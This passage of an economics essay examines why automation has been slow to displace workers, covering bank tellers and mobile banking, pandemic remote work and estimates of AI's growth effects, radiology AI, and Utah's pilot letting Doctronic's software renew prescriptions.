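It is less clear how much of the expansion was due to the machines. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes that many states were relaxing their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, consider deregulation the main driver of change in that period. Tellers were partly lucky that branches became cheaper just as the law allowed banks to open more. Under the old limits, banks might have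 cut teller jobs and kept the savings.

Tellers weren't holding back output, whatever saved their jobs. Each teller supported 54 percent more branches in 2004 than in 1988, a gain of 2.7 percent a year, and customers could get cash at midnight. The operators who rode in automatic elevators in 1954 weren't holding back output either. Their wages were wasted, but passengers reached their floors just as fast. People who cite these jobs as evidence of slow technology tend to count the workers who remained, which is a poor measure of lost growth.

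### The fall in teller numbers

Bessen published this in 2015, when the example was already going out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 526,750 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 607,960 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*. By May 2023 its count had fallen to 340,820, 44 percent fewer than in 2007. Oks uses a different series, available in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), that counts only full-time tellers. The table shows both series.

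| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 225,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

Oks dates the decline in teller jobs from 2010 and argues that the financial crisis didn't cause it, since the number of full-time tellers was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. But the total number of tellers had already fallen by 48,000 by 2010, before mobile banking had spread very far, so the crisis probably contributed.

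The 2012 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projected that the number of tellers would rise slightly, to 567,300 by 2020. The forecasters expected mobile banking to reduce demand but greatly underestimated the effect. The Bureau's count for May 2020 was a quarter below the forecast. The pandemic had begun by then, but two months of it can't explain most of the gap. The current edition of *Tellers* projects a further fall of 13 percent between 2025 and 2035, but I wouldn't rely on it much, given how far off the 2012 forecast was.

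Oks blames the iPhone for the decline in teller jobs. With a banking app, customers could check a balance, pay a bill or deposit a check without going anywhere, so they stopped visiting branches, which then had little need for tellers. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. People could already bank online in the 1990s, but the number of branches kept growing, partly because a home computer couldn't easily take in a paper check, whereas a phone could later photograph one. Businesses also came to handle less cash, which they had needed a nearby branch to keep safe. Tellers had therefore stayed in work partly because of an embodiment bottleneck, the need for somebody to carry paper to a building.

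Branch closures explain only about half of the fall in teller numbers up to 2020. *The demise of branch banking* (2023) counts 90,783 branches at the peak in 2009 and 12 percent fewer in 2020. The number of tellers fell by 24 percent between 2010 and 2020, so the branches that stayed open must also have cut staff, from an average of about 6.2 tellers each to 5.3. These averages are rough because some tellers work for credit unions. Bessen's urban branches were much larger. Oks's account could also explain these staff cuts, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers, but ordinary automation at the counter may have contributed.

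### Which branches close

Narayanan and colleagues studied bank branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023. They compared branches of the same bank, so differences in the quality of banks' apps couldn't explain the results. The most important factor was how much a bank could earn by paying local depositors less than the market rate of interest. Customers who move their money whenever they see a better rate are worth less to a bank. They also tend to be well educated, to own shares and to bank by phone. Banks were more likely to close branches in areas where such people live, and phone-location data show that residents there visited branches less often.

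In *The Decline of Branch Banking*, a set of slides on the same research, Narayanan and colleagues calculate that a fall of one standard deviation in the value of local deposits explains a quarter of the decline in branches during the pandemic. Technology isn't the only cause. *The demise of branch banking* finds that mergers and financially weak banks are also strongly associated with changes in branch numbers. After a merger, a bank may have two branches on the same street and need only one.

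Banks still open branches, often in the same kinds of areas where other banks are closing theirs, because customers who shop around are easier to win from a competitor. Teller numbers have been almost flat since 2023, and the number of full-time tellers has risen by 20,000. The decline may have ended, but evidence from abroad suggests that numbers could fall much further. Narayanan and colleagues report that branches per person have fallen twice as fast in the European Union as in the United States, and that the Netherlands has lost 85 percent of its branches.

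### Automating a task or removing the need for it

Suppose a trip to the bank takes 27 minutes: 20 of travel, 5 in line and 2 at the counter. A cash machine at the branch replaces the last 7 minutes with half a minute, which cuts the total by 24 percent. Even an infinitely fast machine could save only another 30 seconds, because travel is the bottleneck. An app that takes 2 minutes at home is no faster than the teller and slower than the machine, but it cuts the total by 93 percent because it makes the trip unnecessary.

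Oks concludes more generally that a machine that takes over tasks within an existing way of working keeps running into gaps that only a person can fill, and that most of the job losses and productivity gains come later, when somebody finds a way of working that doesn't need those tasks. Oks therefore expects disappointing results from AI that firms slot into human jobs, and much larger ones from firms built around AI. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, also makes the comparison, describing AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase."

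The elevator is a counterexample, because automatic cars replaced operators in the same kinds of shafts and buildings, without any new way of working. The difference is probably that operators had one main task, while tellers had several. Bessen found only one such case among 271 occupations, so Oks is likely right about most jobs. But an AI that could do every task in a job would be more like the automatic elevator, and firms wouldn't have to reorganize before it could replace workers.

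If Oks is right, the next question is how long the reorganization will take. Thirty years passed between Citibank's gamble and the fall in teller numbers, but for most of that time banks were waiting for a device that someone else would invent for other reasons. Oks expects a shorter wait with AI because AI can eventually help design the new arrangements. That is plausible, but neither case is evidence for it.

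### Whether customers wanted the teller

Richer and better-educated people switched to digital banking sooner than others, even though richer customers could more easily afford personal service. This fits poorly with Imas's expectation that demand for human service grows with income, at least for services this routine. It also casts doubt on the idea that customers wanted a person all along, which the usual story of tellers becoming relationship bankers suggests.

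Narayanan and colleagues find only weak evidence that local lending affects which branches close. Lending was another reason to expect branches to stay open, because it is where knowing the customer matters most, and older research found that the distance between banker and borrower was important. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a banker no longer has to be nearby to have a relationship with a borrower, not that relationships have stopped mattering. Some of that relationship may continue without a teller, through phone calls with a loan officer.

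The job descriptions also suggest that relationships are a small part of the work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2012 edition, tellers "seek out customers who might want to buy more financial products." In the current one, they "may recommend" products and refer anyone interested to a colleague. New tellers still need only a high school diploma and short training. Their pay is better evidence for the relationship story. The median teller's pay rose from 71 percent of the median for all workers in 2010 to 84 percent in 2025. The remaining work may have become more valuable, or banks may just have had to pay more to fill low-wage jobs.

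Most customers seem to have visited branches for cash and checks, and banks used those visits to build relationships. The relationships lasted until a new channel made the visits unnecessary. Some people who still use branches may want to deal with a person, and others may be slow to change. Branch data can't easily separate the two groups, because customers who are slow to go digital also tend to keep their money in accounts that pay little interest, which gives banks another reason to keep the branches they use open.

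Habit was clearly part of it. Teller numbers fell by a little under 3 percent a year in the 2010s and by 7 percent a year between 2020 and 2023. Narayanan and colleagues call the pandemic a "teachable moment," in which many people learned that technology could replace being there in person. Banking apps already worked well in 2019, but many customers hadn't had a strong enough reason to try them.

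## The shift to remote work in 2020

In the spring of 2020, much of the economy had to manage within weeks without people being in the same place. Millions of office workers had to do their jobs over video calls, and bank customers who had never used an app had to try one. American GDP fell by 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, a severe drop but a smaller one than many economists had predicted. If most work needed physical presence, output should have fallen much further.

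Epoch AI takes this as evidence that in-person work won't hold AI back much, and estimates that automating all remote work would probably raise GDP more than tenfold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of 19 percent for nearly the same scenario, in which cognitive work becomes infinitely productive. The estimates differ mainly because they use different values for the elasticity of substitution, σ, and Epoch AI bases much of its case for a high value on the pandemic.

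### How much work people can do from home

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated early in the pandemic that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes almost 1,000 occupations, partly through surveys. They classified an occupation as impossible to do at home if it met any of 15 conditions they chose, such as using email less than once a month, working outdoors every day or needing to handle and move objects. The jobs that could be done from home pay better than average, so they account for 46 percent of wages.

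Dingel and Neiman call 37 percent an upper bound because their method ignores anything that makes working from home difficult but not impossible. The method wrongly counts childcare workers, ushers and kindergarten teachers as able to work from home, and travel agents and telephone operators as unable to. These errors partly cancel out, and when Dingel and Neiman rated occupations by hand, they found only slightly fewer that people could do at home. Teachers affect the total most, and counting all of them as unable to work from home would lower it by about six percentage points.

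Performing for the public or working directly with it was the condition that most often ruled out a job by itself, excluding 8.6 percent of jobs. Some of these workers, like bank tellers in the past, may have to be there only because the customers are.

Epoch AI looked at tasks instead of whole jobs. It had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person, and the model labeled 34 percent as remote. But only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. Epoch AI suggests that this is so far below Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent because they were asking what people could manage during a pandemic, when standards were lower.

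If occupations have similar numbers of tasks, the fully remote 13 percent contain well under half of all remote tasks. The rest belong to mixed jobs such as nursing, which includes both keeping records and turning patients. Workers in mixed jobs can move to the bottleneck tasks more easily. A nurse whose record-keeping is automated can spend more time with patients without retraining or changing employers.

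### From a modest recession to a high σ

Epoch AI reasons that if remote and in-person work were strong complements, the loss of in-person work would have caused bottlenecks throughout the economy. Instead, about a third of workers began working from home and GDP fell by 9 percent. That fall may have come largely from the millions of people who stopped working altogether.

A rough calculation shows how a fall in GDP translates into a value of σ. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) estimates that Americans worked about 7 percent of paid days at home in 2019. In a survey cited by Dingel and Neiman, 35 percent of respondents worked entirely from home in May 2020. If home work and on-site work are treated as separate inputs, home work grew fivefold and on-site work shrank by 30 percent. Output would then have fallen by 26 percent if σ were 0.5, 20 percent if it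 were 1, and 9 percent if it were 3.

Epoch AI's own fit to US data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9. Epoch AI warns readers to take the exact number "with a huge grain of salt" and relies only on σ being well above 1.

Even that weaker claim looks doubtful outside the United States. In the United Kingdom, about 5 percent of people mainly worked from home in 2019, and 37 percent of employees worked from home in April and May 2020. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that British GDP fell by 22.1 percent. The same rough calculation gives a σ of about 1.3. The two countries surely don't combine tasks so differently, but their lockdowns differed, and the calculation includes the effects of the lockdowns in σ.

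Epoch AI also uses evidence from before the pandemic. A review of 682 estimates suggests that σ between skilled and unskilled workers is about 4, after a correction for publication bias. But workers can seem more interchangeable than the tasks they do, because firms can reassign them, as Jones and Tonetti argue about capital and labor. For example, a graduate can stock shelves, but a well-written report doesn't make up for empty ones. For its pessimistic case, Epoch AI uses a σ of 0.5, a common estimate for substitution between food and everything else.

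### What the lockdowns tested

An accountant who took a laptop home in March 2020 kept doing the same accounts, which shows that accounting was already a remote task. The country had about as much accounting as before and far fewer haircuts. The accountant's move is therefore not evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks, which measures how well extra accounting makes up for missing haircuts.

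Later data fit this reading. *A new equilibrium* (2025) finds that the occupations that went remote during lockdowns and stayed remote were mainly professional jobs that already had suitable ways of working or could develop them. Occupations with almost no remote work before the pandemic, mostly non-office jobs, could move only a small fraction of their tasks online, and only temporarily. If remote tasks could easily replace in-person ones, those occupations should have changed the most, since they had the most in-person work to replace.

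The in-person workers the economy needed most, such as nurses, farm workers and truck drivers, also kept going to work, so the lockdowns don't show what would happen without them. Pichler and colleagues built a model of the British economy that separates critical inputs from the rest. They had industry analysts rate whether each of 55 industries could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. A steel mill, for example, can't run without iron or energy, but it can manage for a while without restaurants or management consultants. In the model, firms need their critical inputs in fixed proportions (a σ of zero among them) and can ignore the others.

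In May 2020 this model predicted that British GDP would fall by 21.5 percent, close to the actual 22.1 percent. The median forecast by other institutions was 16.6 percent, and the Bank of England expected 30 percent. The model allowed no substitution between critical inputs. When Pichler and colleagues made every input critical and the shocks severe, the simulated economy almost completely collapsed. Several combinations of shock size and rigidity fit the data about equally well, so economists can't estimate σ from the fall in GDP unless they also know how much essential work stopped. Two months is also a short test, because a company can postpone repairs, use up its stocks and do without training new staff for that long, but not for ten years.

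Productivity figures have a similar problem as a measure of how well remote work went. British output per hour rose by 0.4 percent in 2020, but Gulf Today's *UK productivity rose in 2020 as lockdown hit low paid jobs* (2021) attributes the rise to the loss of hours in low-paid retail and hospitality jobs, which raised the average.

### Losses that GDP didn't record

Statisticians can also overstate how well remote work went if they count a worse service as the same service. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem, citing telehealth as an example. Schools are a better test, because Britain's statistics office, the ONS, tried to measure the difference. In April 2020, primary school teachers worked 71 percent of their normal hours and reported that 40 percent of remote learning depended on parents. Multiplying 0.71 by the remaining 0.60 gives 0.43, so the ONS counted a remote pupil as 43 percent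 of a pupil in class. The figure for secondary pupils, who needed less help from their parents, was 68 percent. By June the two figures had risen to 58 and 77 percent.

The ONS later made its methods more consistent, which lowered the value it assigned to remote lessons in the first lockdown. In the revised figures, education output fell by 36.7 percent in the second quarter of 2020. These figures measure the amount of teaching but not its quality.

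The US Bureau of Economic Analysis measured school output mainly by what schools spent. It deducted lost instruction time but apparently counted remote lessons much like in-person ones. According to the ONS's comparison of national methods, only a few countries reduced their estimates to account for remote teaching.

This objection is correct but doesn't change the 2020 figures much. The ONS revision took 13.6 points off education output and 0.5 points off GDP. At that ratio, the whole fall in British education output lowered GDP by about 1.3 points, and an American adjustment of similar size would still leave a modest recession. The larger loss from remote schooling comes later, so 2020 GDP doesn't include it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2021) projects that the affected pupils will be less productive as workers, which would reduce American GDP for decades.

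### What automating remote work would add

The pandemic doesn't provide a usable estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so the gain has to be calculated for a range of possible values. A starting point is the formula for infinitely productive AI from Jones and Tonetti's model. If σ is 0.5 and the share of remote tasks is 34 percent, Epoch AI's figure, output rises to 1/(1 − 0.34), or about 1.5 times its old level.

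Epoch AI also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers take up in-person tasks. Out of every hundred workers, 17 would move, raising the number doing in-person work from 66 to 83, or by 26 percent. Once remote labor is unlimited, output in this formula is proportional to in-person labor, so output would rise by a total factor of 1.5 × 1.26, or about 1.9, which is the doubling in Epoch AI's pessimistic case. The table gives the results for other values of σ, with the growth rates they would imply if nothing else changed.

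| σ | Output if nobody moves | Output if half move | Annual growth if half move over 10 years | Annual growth if half move over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.75 | 3.5 times | 4.4 times | 15.9% | 5.0% |

Epoch AI's pessimistic case and Jones and Tonetti's model therefore nearly agree when they use the same σ, although their headline numbers are much further apart. Most of the remaining gap depends on whether accountants and programmers can become useful at in-person work. Moving one worker in six to in-person work would be a huge change and could take many years, though it would be easier in mixed jobs, where people only have to change how they spend the day. The formula also leaves out the buildings and equipment that the extra in-person workers would need.

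The tenfold gain requires an economy in which remote work can easily replace other work. In its optimistic case, Epoch AI sets σ at 10 and multiplies remote labor by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. With a hundredfold increase, the formula gives about 31 times today's output, because at that σ output can grow through remote work with hardly any more food, housing or nursing. When σ is 0.5, most of those digital workers would add almost nothing, since ten times as much remote labor raises output to 1.8 times today's level and an infinite amount raises it to only 1.9 times.

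Epoch AI also considers that the recession may have been mild because people could do a very large share of tasks remotely and had gone to the office for a small gain in productivity. It argues that the conclusion would be the same, because AI could then take over more of the economy. The effect would be larger, but with σ at 0.5 and half the displaced workers moving, a tenfold gain would require about 75 percent of tasks to be remote, more than twice the share Epoch AI found. Dingel and Neiman's figures, 46 percent of wages and 37 percent of jobs, give a gain of about 2.4 times.

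Doubling GDP over ten years would still mean growth about three times as fast as the long-run American average for income per person. But the gain would happen only once, and growth would then depend on how fast in-person work improved. The pandemic gives little reason to expect more than that from remote work alone.

### What stayed remote

For work that people could do on a computer, being in the office was much less necessary than almost everyone's behavior before 2020 had implied. Video calls and shared files already existed, and working from home had been spreading slowly. The pandemic permanently raised it by as much as almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

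Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2020) argue in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* that remote work jumped because it becomes more productive when others do it too. A video call is useful only if colleagues and clients also take video calls. No single firm could make everyone switch, so firms waited until the pandemic forced them to switch together. Davis and colleagues think the gains would have come eventually without the pandemic. AI may face similar delays where its value depends on customers and suppliers also changing how they work, and there may be no similar shock to make them all change at once.

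Much of the work then returned to the office. Graduates with advanced degrees worked 59 percent of their days at home in 2020, 36 percent in 2023 and 33 percent so far in 2026. Across all workers, the share was about 26 percent in July 2026. Over the past year, 12 percent of full-time employees were fully remote, 26 percent split their time between home and work, and 62 percent were always on site. If Dingel and Neiman are right that 37 percent of jobs can be done entirely from home, only about a third of those jobs are fully remote.

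Employers, more than employees, seem to want people back in the office. Barrero and colleagues find that employees who have worked from home would like about half a day more of it each week than they get. In an earlier study that Davis and colleagues cite, applicants for call-center jobs were willing to give up 8 percent of their pay to work from home. Firms that insist on the office may be passing up similar savings on wages, as well as savings on rent. They have had six years to judge the tradeoff, so they presumably think having people there is worth more, though they could be wrong.

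Direct measurements suggest that working in person has a moderate benefit, which depends on the type of work. Fully remote work is associated with 10 to 20 percent lower productivity than in-person work, according to City AM's *Even if the pandemic hadn’t happened, we would have all ended up working remotely*. But two studies that Davis and colleagues cite found that call-center workers were more productive at home. Collaborative work probably benefits more from an office, since colleagues there don't have to schedule every conversation, while home is often better for work that needs concentration.

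Davis and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between a day at home and a day in the office at 3.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.1. The accountant's move depends on this elasticity, which is fairly high, but the estimate covers only people in occupations that allow remote work. A penalty of 10 to 20 percent for not being in the room would rarely matter for AI, because a digital worker could easily be cheap enough to make up for it.

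Telehealth use in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, rose sharply in 2020. It has declined since early 2021 but remains above its pre-pandemic level, according to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026). Telehealth is growing again among Americans with medical claims in FAIR Health, a private insurance database. It rose from 5.0 percent of medical claim lines in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 5.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to AAPP's *Mental Health Continues To Drive Most Telehealth Claims*.

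Telehealth use varied widely between kinds of care. From 2021 to 2023, more than 45 percent of visits for mental health conditions took place by telehealth, compared with 3.3 percent of other visits, according to a study reported by HealthDay (2026). Payment rules may explain some of the gap, since Medicare's support for telehealth outside mental health has been temporary. Distance doesn't seem to explain much. The federal health research agency AHRQ found that privately insured patients outside metropolitan areas, who often live farther from a doctor, used telehealth for 2.5 percent of visits to providers other than mental health specialists, compared with 3.7 percent in metropolitan areas. Many visits outside mental health probably involve an examination, test or procedure that requires the patient to be there.

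Psychotherapy depends on trust more than most medicine does, and it moved online more easily than almost any other kind of care. Patients were evidently willing to confide in someone on a screen, but that person was still a licensed therapist whom they could get to know and, if necessary, complain about. Video calls removed the bottleneck of physical presence but not that of trust, so we can't infer from their success whether patients would accept the same care from software.

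## Medical decisions: radiology and Utah's prescription pilot

Radiologists work from screens, and most patients never meet the one who reads their scan, so neither physical presence nor a personal relationship should protect the job much. If radiologists are still hard to replace, the reason is more likely accountability, the difficulty of checking the work, or the limits of the software.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists treating American Medicare patients in 2023, and projects 26 percent more by 2055 even if training programs don't expand. The New York Times reported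 in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Deena Mousa, writing in Works in Progress the same year, put their average pay at $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent in that time, so the real increase was about 9 percent, but even that would normally be unexpected in a profession that was being replaced.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized roughly a thousand AI tools for radiology by the end of 2025, about three quarters of all the medical AI tools on its list. Hinton told the Times that he had worded his prediction too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

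### Why a thousand tools didn't replace radiologists

Most of the tools check for one thing, such as bleeding on a head scan. A radiologist has to notice any abnormality, including those the scan wasn't ordered to find. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans and talking to other doctors. If software did all the reading instantly and the other work per scan stayed the same, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 times as many scans, but hospitals would still need most of their radiologists.

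Tools have also performed worse in new hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that accuracy drops by up to 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from outside the places where it was trained. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some tools have done well in ordinary use. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 80,000 women, published by Lång and colleagues in 2023, software sorted the mammograms by risk so that most needed one radiologist instead of two. The reading workload fell by 44 percent, and the screening found at least as many cancers. A radiologist still looked at every image. In the United States, federal law requires a physician to interpret each mammogram.

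The radiologist who signs the report is liable for it. According to Mousa, some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. AI can even raise the radiologist's legal risk. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 73 percent when the AI had spotted the bleed. A radiologist who might have to defend every disagreement with the software has little reason to read scans less carefully.

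Insurers pay a physician to interpret the scan and usually pay nothing extra for the use of AI, so a hospital has to recover the cost of an AI tool from the time it saves. The tool saves little time if a radiologist still has to read the scan.

Demand for scans has also grown. Radiologists became much faster when hospitals replaced film with digital images, and Mousa reports that imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. As with bank branches, lower production costs led to more output, which is good for both growth and employment. An aging population adds to demand.

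These causes are hard to rank because each makes the others worse. The best test is a neighboring field, diabetic eye screening, where several of them were absent. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor looking at them. The task is narrow, and the company tested the system in ordinary primary care clinics, accepts liability for its errors and carries malpractice insurance. A billing code followed in 2021. Yet Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for this kind of exam by mid-2023, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. Settling who is liable made the product possible, but clinics still had to buy cameras and change their routines.

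### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further and tried to remove the physician from a treatment decision. State law allows only licensed professionals to renew a prescription, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that the state won't enforce particular rules against one company for up to a year. It signed one in October 2025 with Doctronic, a startup that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors.

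The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) exempts Doctronic from action by the state's licensing division for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. The law doesn't change, and patients keep every right to sue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

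The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (Mello 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. If nothing looks wrong, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, and otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors cost $39 when the company applied.

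Physicians were supposed to withdraw in stages. They would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy, check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then review a sample of 5 to 10 percent each month. The state has since slowed this down. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions before it can leave the first phase, and the state must approve the move. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the agreement's drug list, that means about 2,250 reviewed prescriptions instead of 250.

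### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a physician. Reports differ on how often physicians agreed with the AI because the state measured agreement in two ways, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, that physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approvals from either physician, the agreement rate was 97 percent. The table applies these percentages to 100 requests.

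| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought this was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 91 percent figure is fairer because second opinions could only raise the AI's score. Nobody took a second look at the renewals that the first physician had approved. Utah officials argue in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. That is a reasonable standard, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

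Doctronic's headline figure is less relevant than it sounds because it comes from a study of urgent-care video visits, not prescription renewals. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, reports the company's claim that its system matches human clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. In the study, which the company's application describes, the AI's treatment plan fit the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 visits, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent.

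After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because serious harm should be rare. When n cases pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which is 1.2 percent for 250 prescriptions. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At that upper limit, 20,000 renewals would seriously harm 240 people.

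The AI hasn't yet saved physicians much work, since they were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon, but the state has apparently not announced full automation for any group of drugs. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and an extension wasn't automatic.

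Even under full automation, physicians would still see about 35 of every 100 requests if the AI kept passing 28 percent to them and they sampled a tenth of the rest. At equal time per case, each physician could cover 2.8 times as many renewals. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the AI passes the difficult cases to physicians.

### What physicians object to

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Nolan that patients are at risk whenever a clinical decision lacks physician oversight, and that even a small error rate causes harm across many patients. The same is true of errors by overworked doctors, so the argument depends on which error rate is lower. The American College of Physicians (2026) objects more precisely that a high rate of agreement doesn't show that a system is safe, because the few disagreements may be the dangerous cases. The College wants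 independent evidence, including evidence of which problems the AI misses, before physicians stop reviewing renewals.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned about the deal only after the two sides had made it, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, and the pilot continued. The reply addressed the immediate risk but not the plan to remove that physician. Officials later set up a working group with the board, and they have removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

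Physicians also use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a checkup, and Mello warns that patients could miss that visit if renewals are automatic. Elevator operators similarly had a second function, which was to make passengers feel safe. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. The need for a physical measurement is an embodiment bottleneck, though a cheap cuff at home would remove much of it.

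The best reply is that ordinary renewals are often careless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes doctors working through queues of requests with little individual review, often for colleagues' patients. Pharmacists in most states can already give out an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone. The memo also cites an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and without the AI they may run out of pills. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. For blood thinners, it proposes a physician visit after about 90 days and two reviews a year after that, with current lab results on file. The riskier drugs would therefore still require some human work.

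The pilot is also vulnerable under federal law, because the FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical care and Utah can't waive federal rules. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the agency's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but a future administration could decide otherwise.

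Utah still approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and three more pilots by October, according to Vaidya (2026), *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One of the three lets Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. Two physicians approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and a physician checks those of up to 500 more afterwards. To advance, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Legion needs more than 98 percent agreement in its first phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91 percent would fail both tests, and its 97 percent would pass only Nolla's, so the result depends heavily on how the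 state counts agreement. About 40 more proposals were waiting when officials prepared their slides for the board.

### Whether patients accept advice from software

Patients might refuse medical AI even if regulators and insurers allow it. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment. Forty percent signed up when a doctor was going to do it, compared with 26 percent when a computer was, although both groups read that the assessment was equally accurate.

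More recent experiments suggest that the resistance has to do with the AI label. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed more than 2,000 people the same medical advice, labeled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician. If they had mainly wanted someone to answer for the advice, including a physician should have removed the penalty, so they were probably reacting to AI's involvement.

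The preference disappears when answers aren't labeled. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues (2025), 300 people couldn't reliably tell an AI's medical answers from doctors' answers, and they trusted the AI's at least as much, including those that physicians had judged inaccurate. Patients' trust is therefore a poor safeguard against bad AI advice, because many of them won't notice it.

These experiments also leave out price and waiting time, which are the main reasons to use Doctronic. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts," but he gave no number, and the people who come back are those who already didn't mind software. Still, a gap of 14 percentage points in sign-ups for a free service isn't large, and a renewal that costs $4 and takes less than half an hour could plausibly close it. The wish for a human might last much longer for cancer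 diagnoses.

### Whether a human has to answer for the decision

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription in the Utah pilot. In its FAQ, the state cites this as proof that a practitioner is accountable, and says the licensing standards for that person are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, which exempts a physician from discipline for unprofessional conduct if the physician merely serves as the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. Unless the state has since amended that clause, the physician in the later phases will be little more than a name, and the company will in practice be accountable for mistakes.

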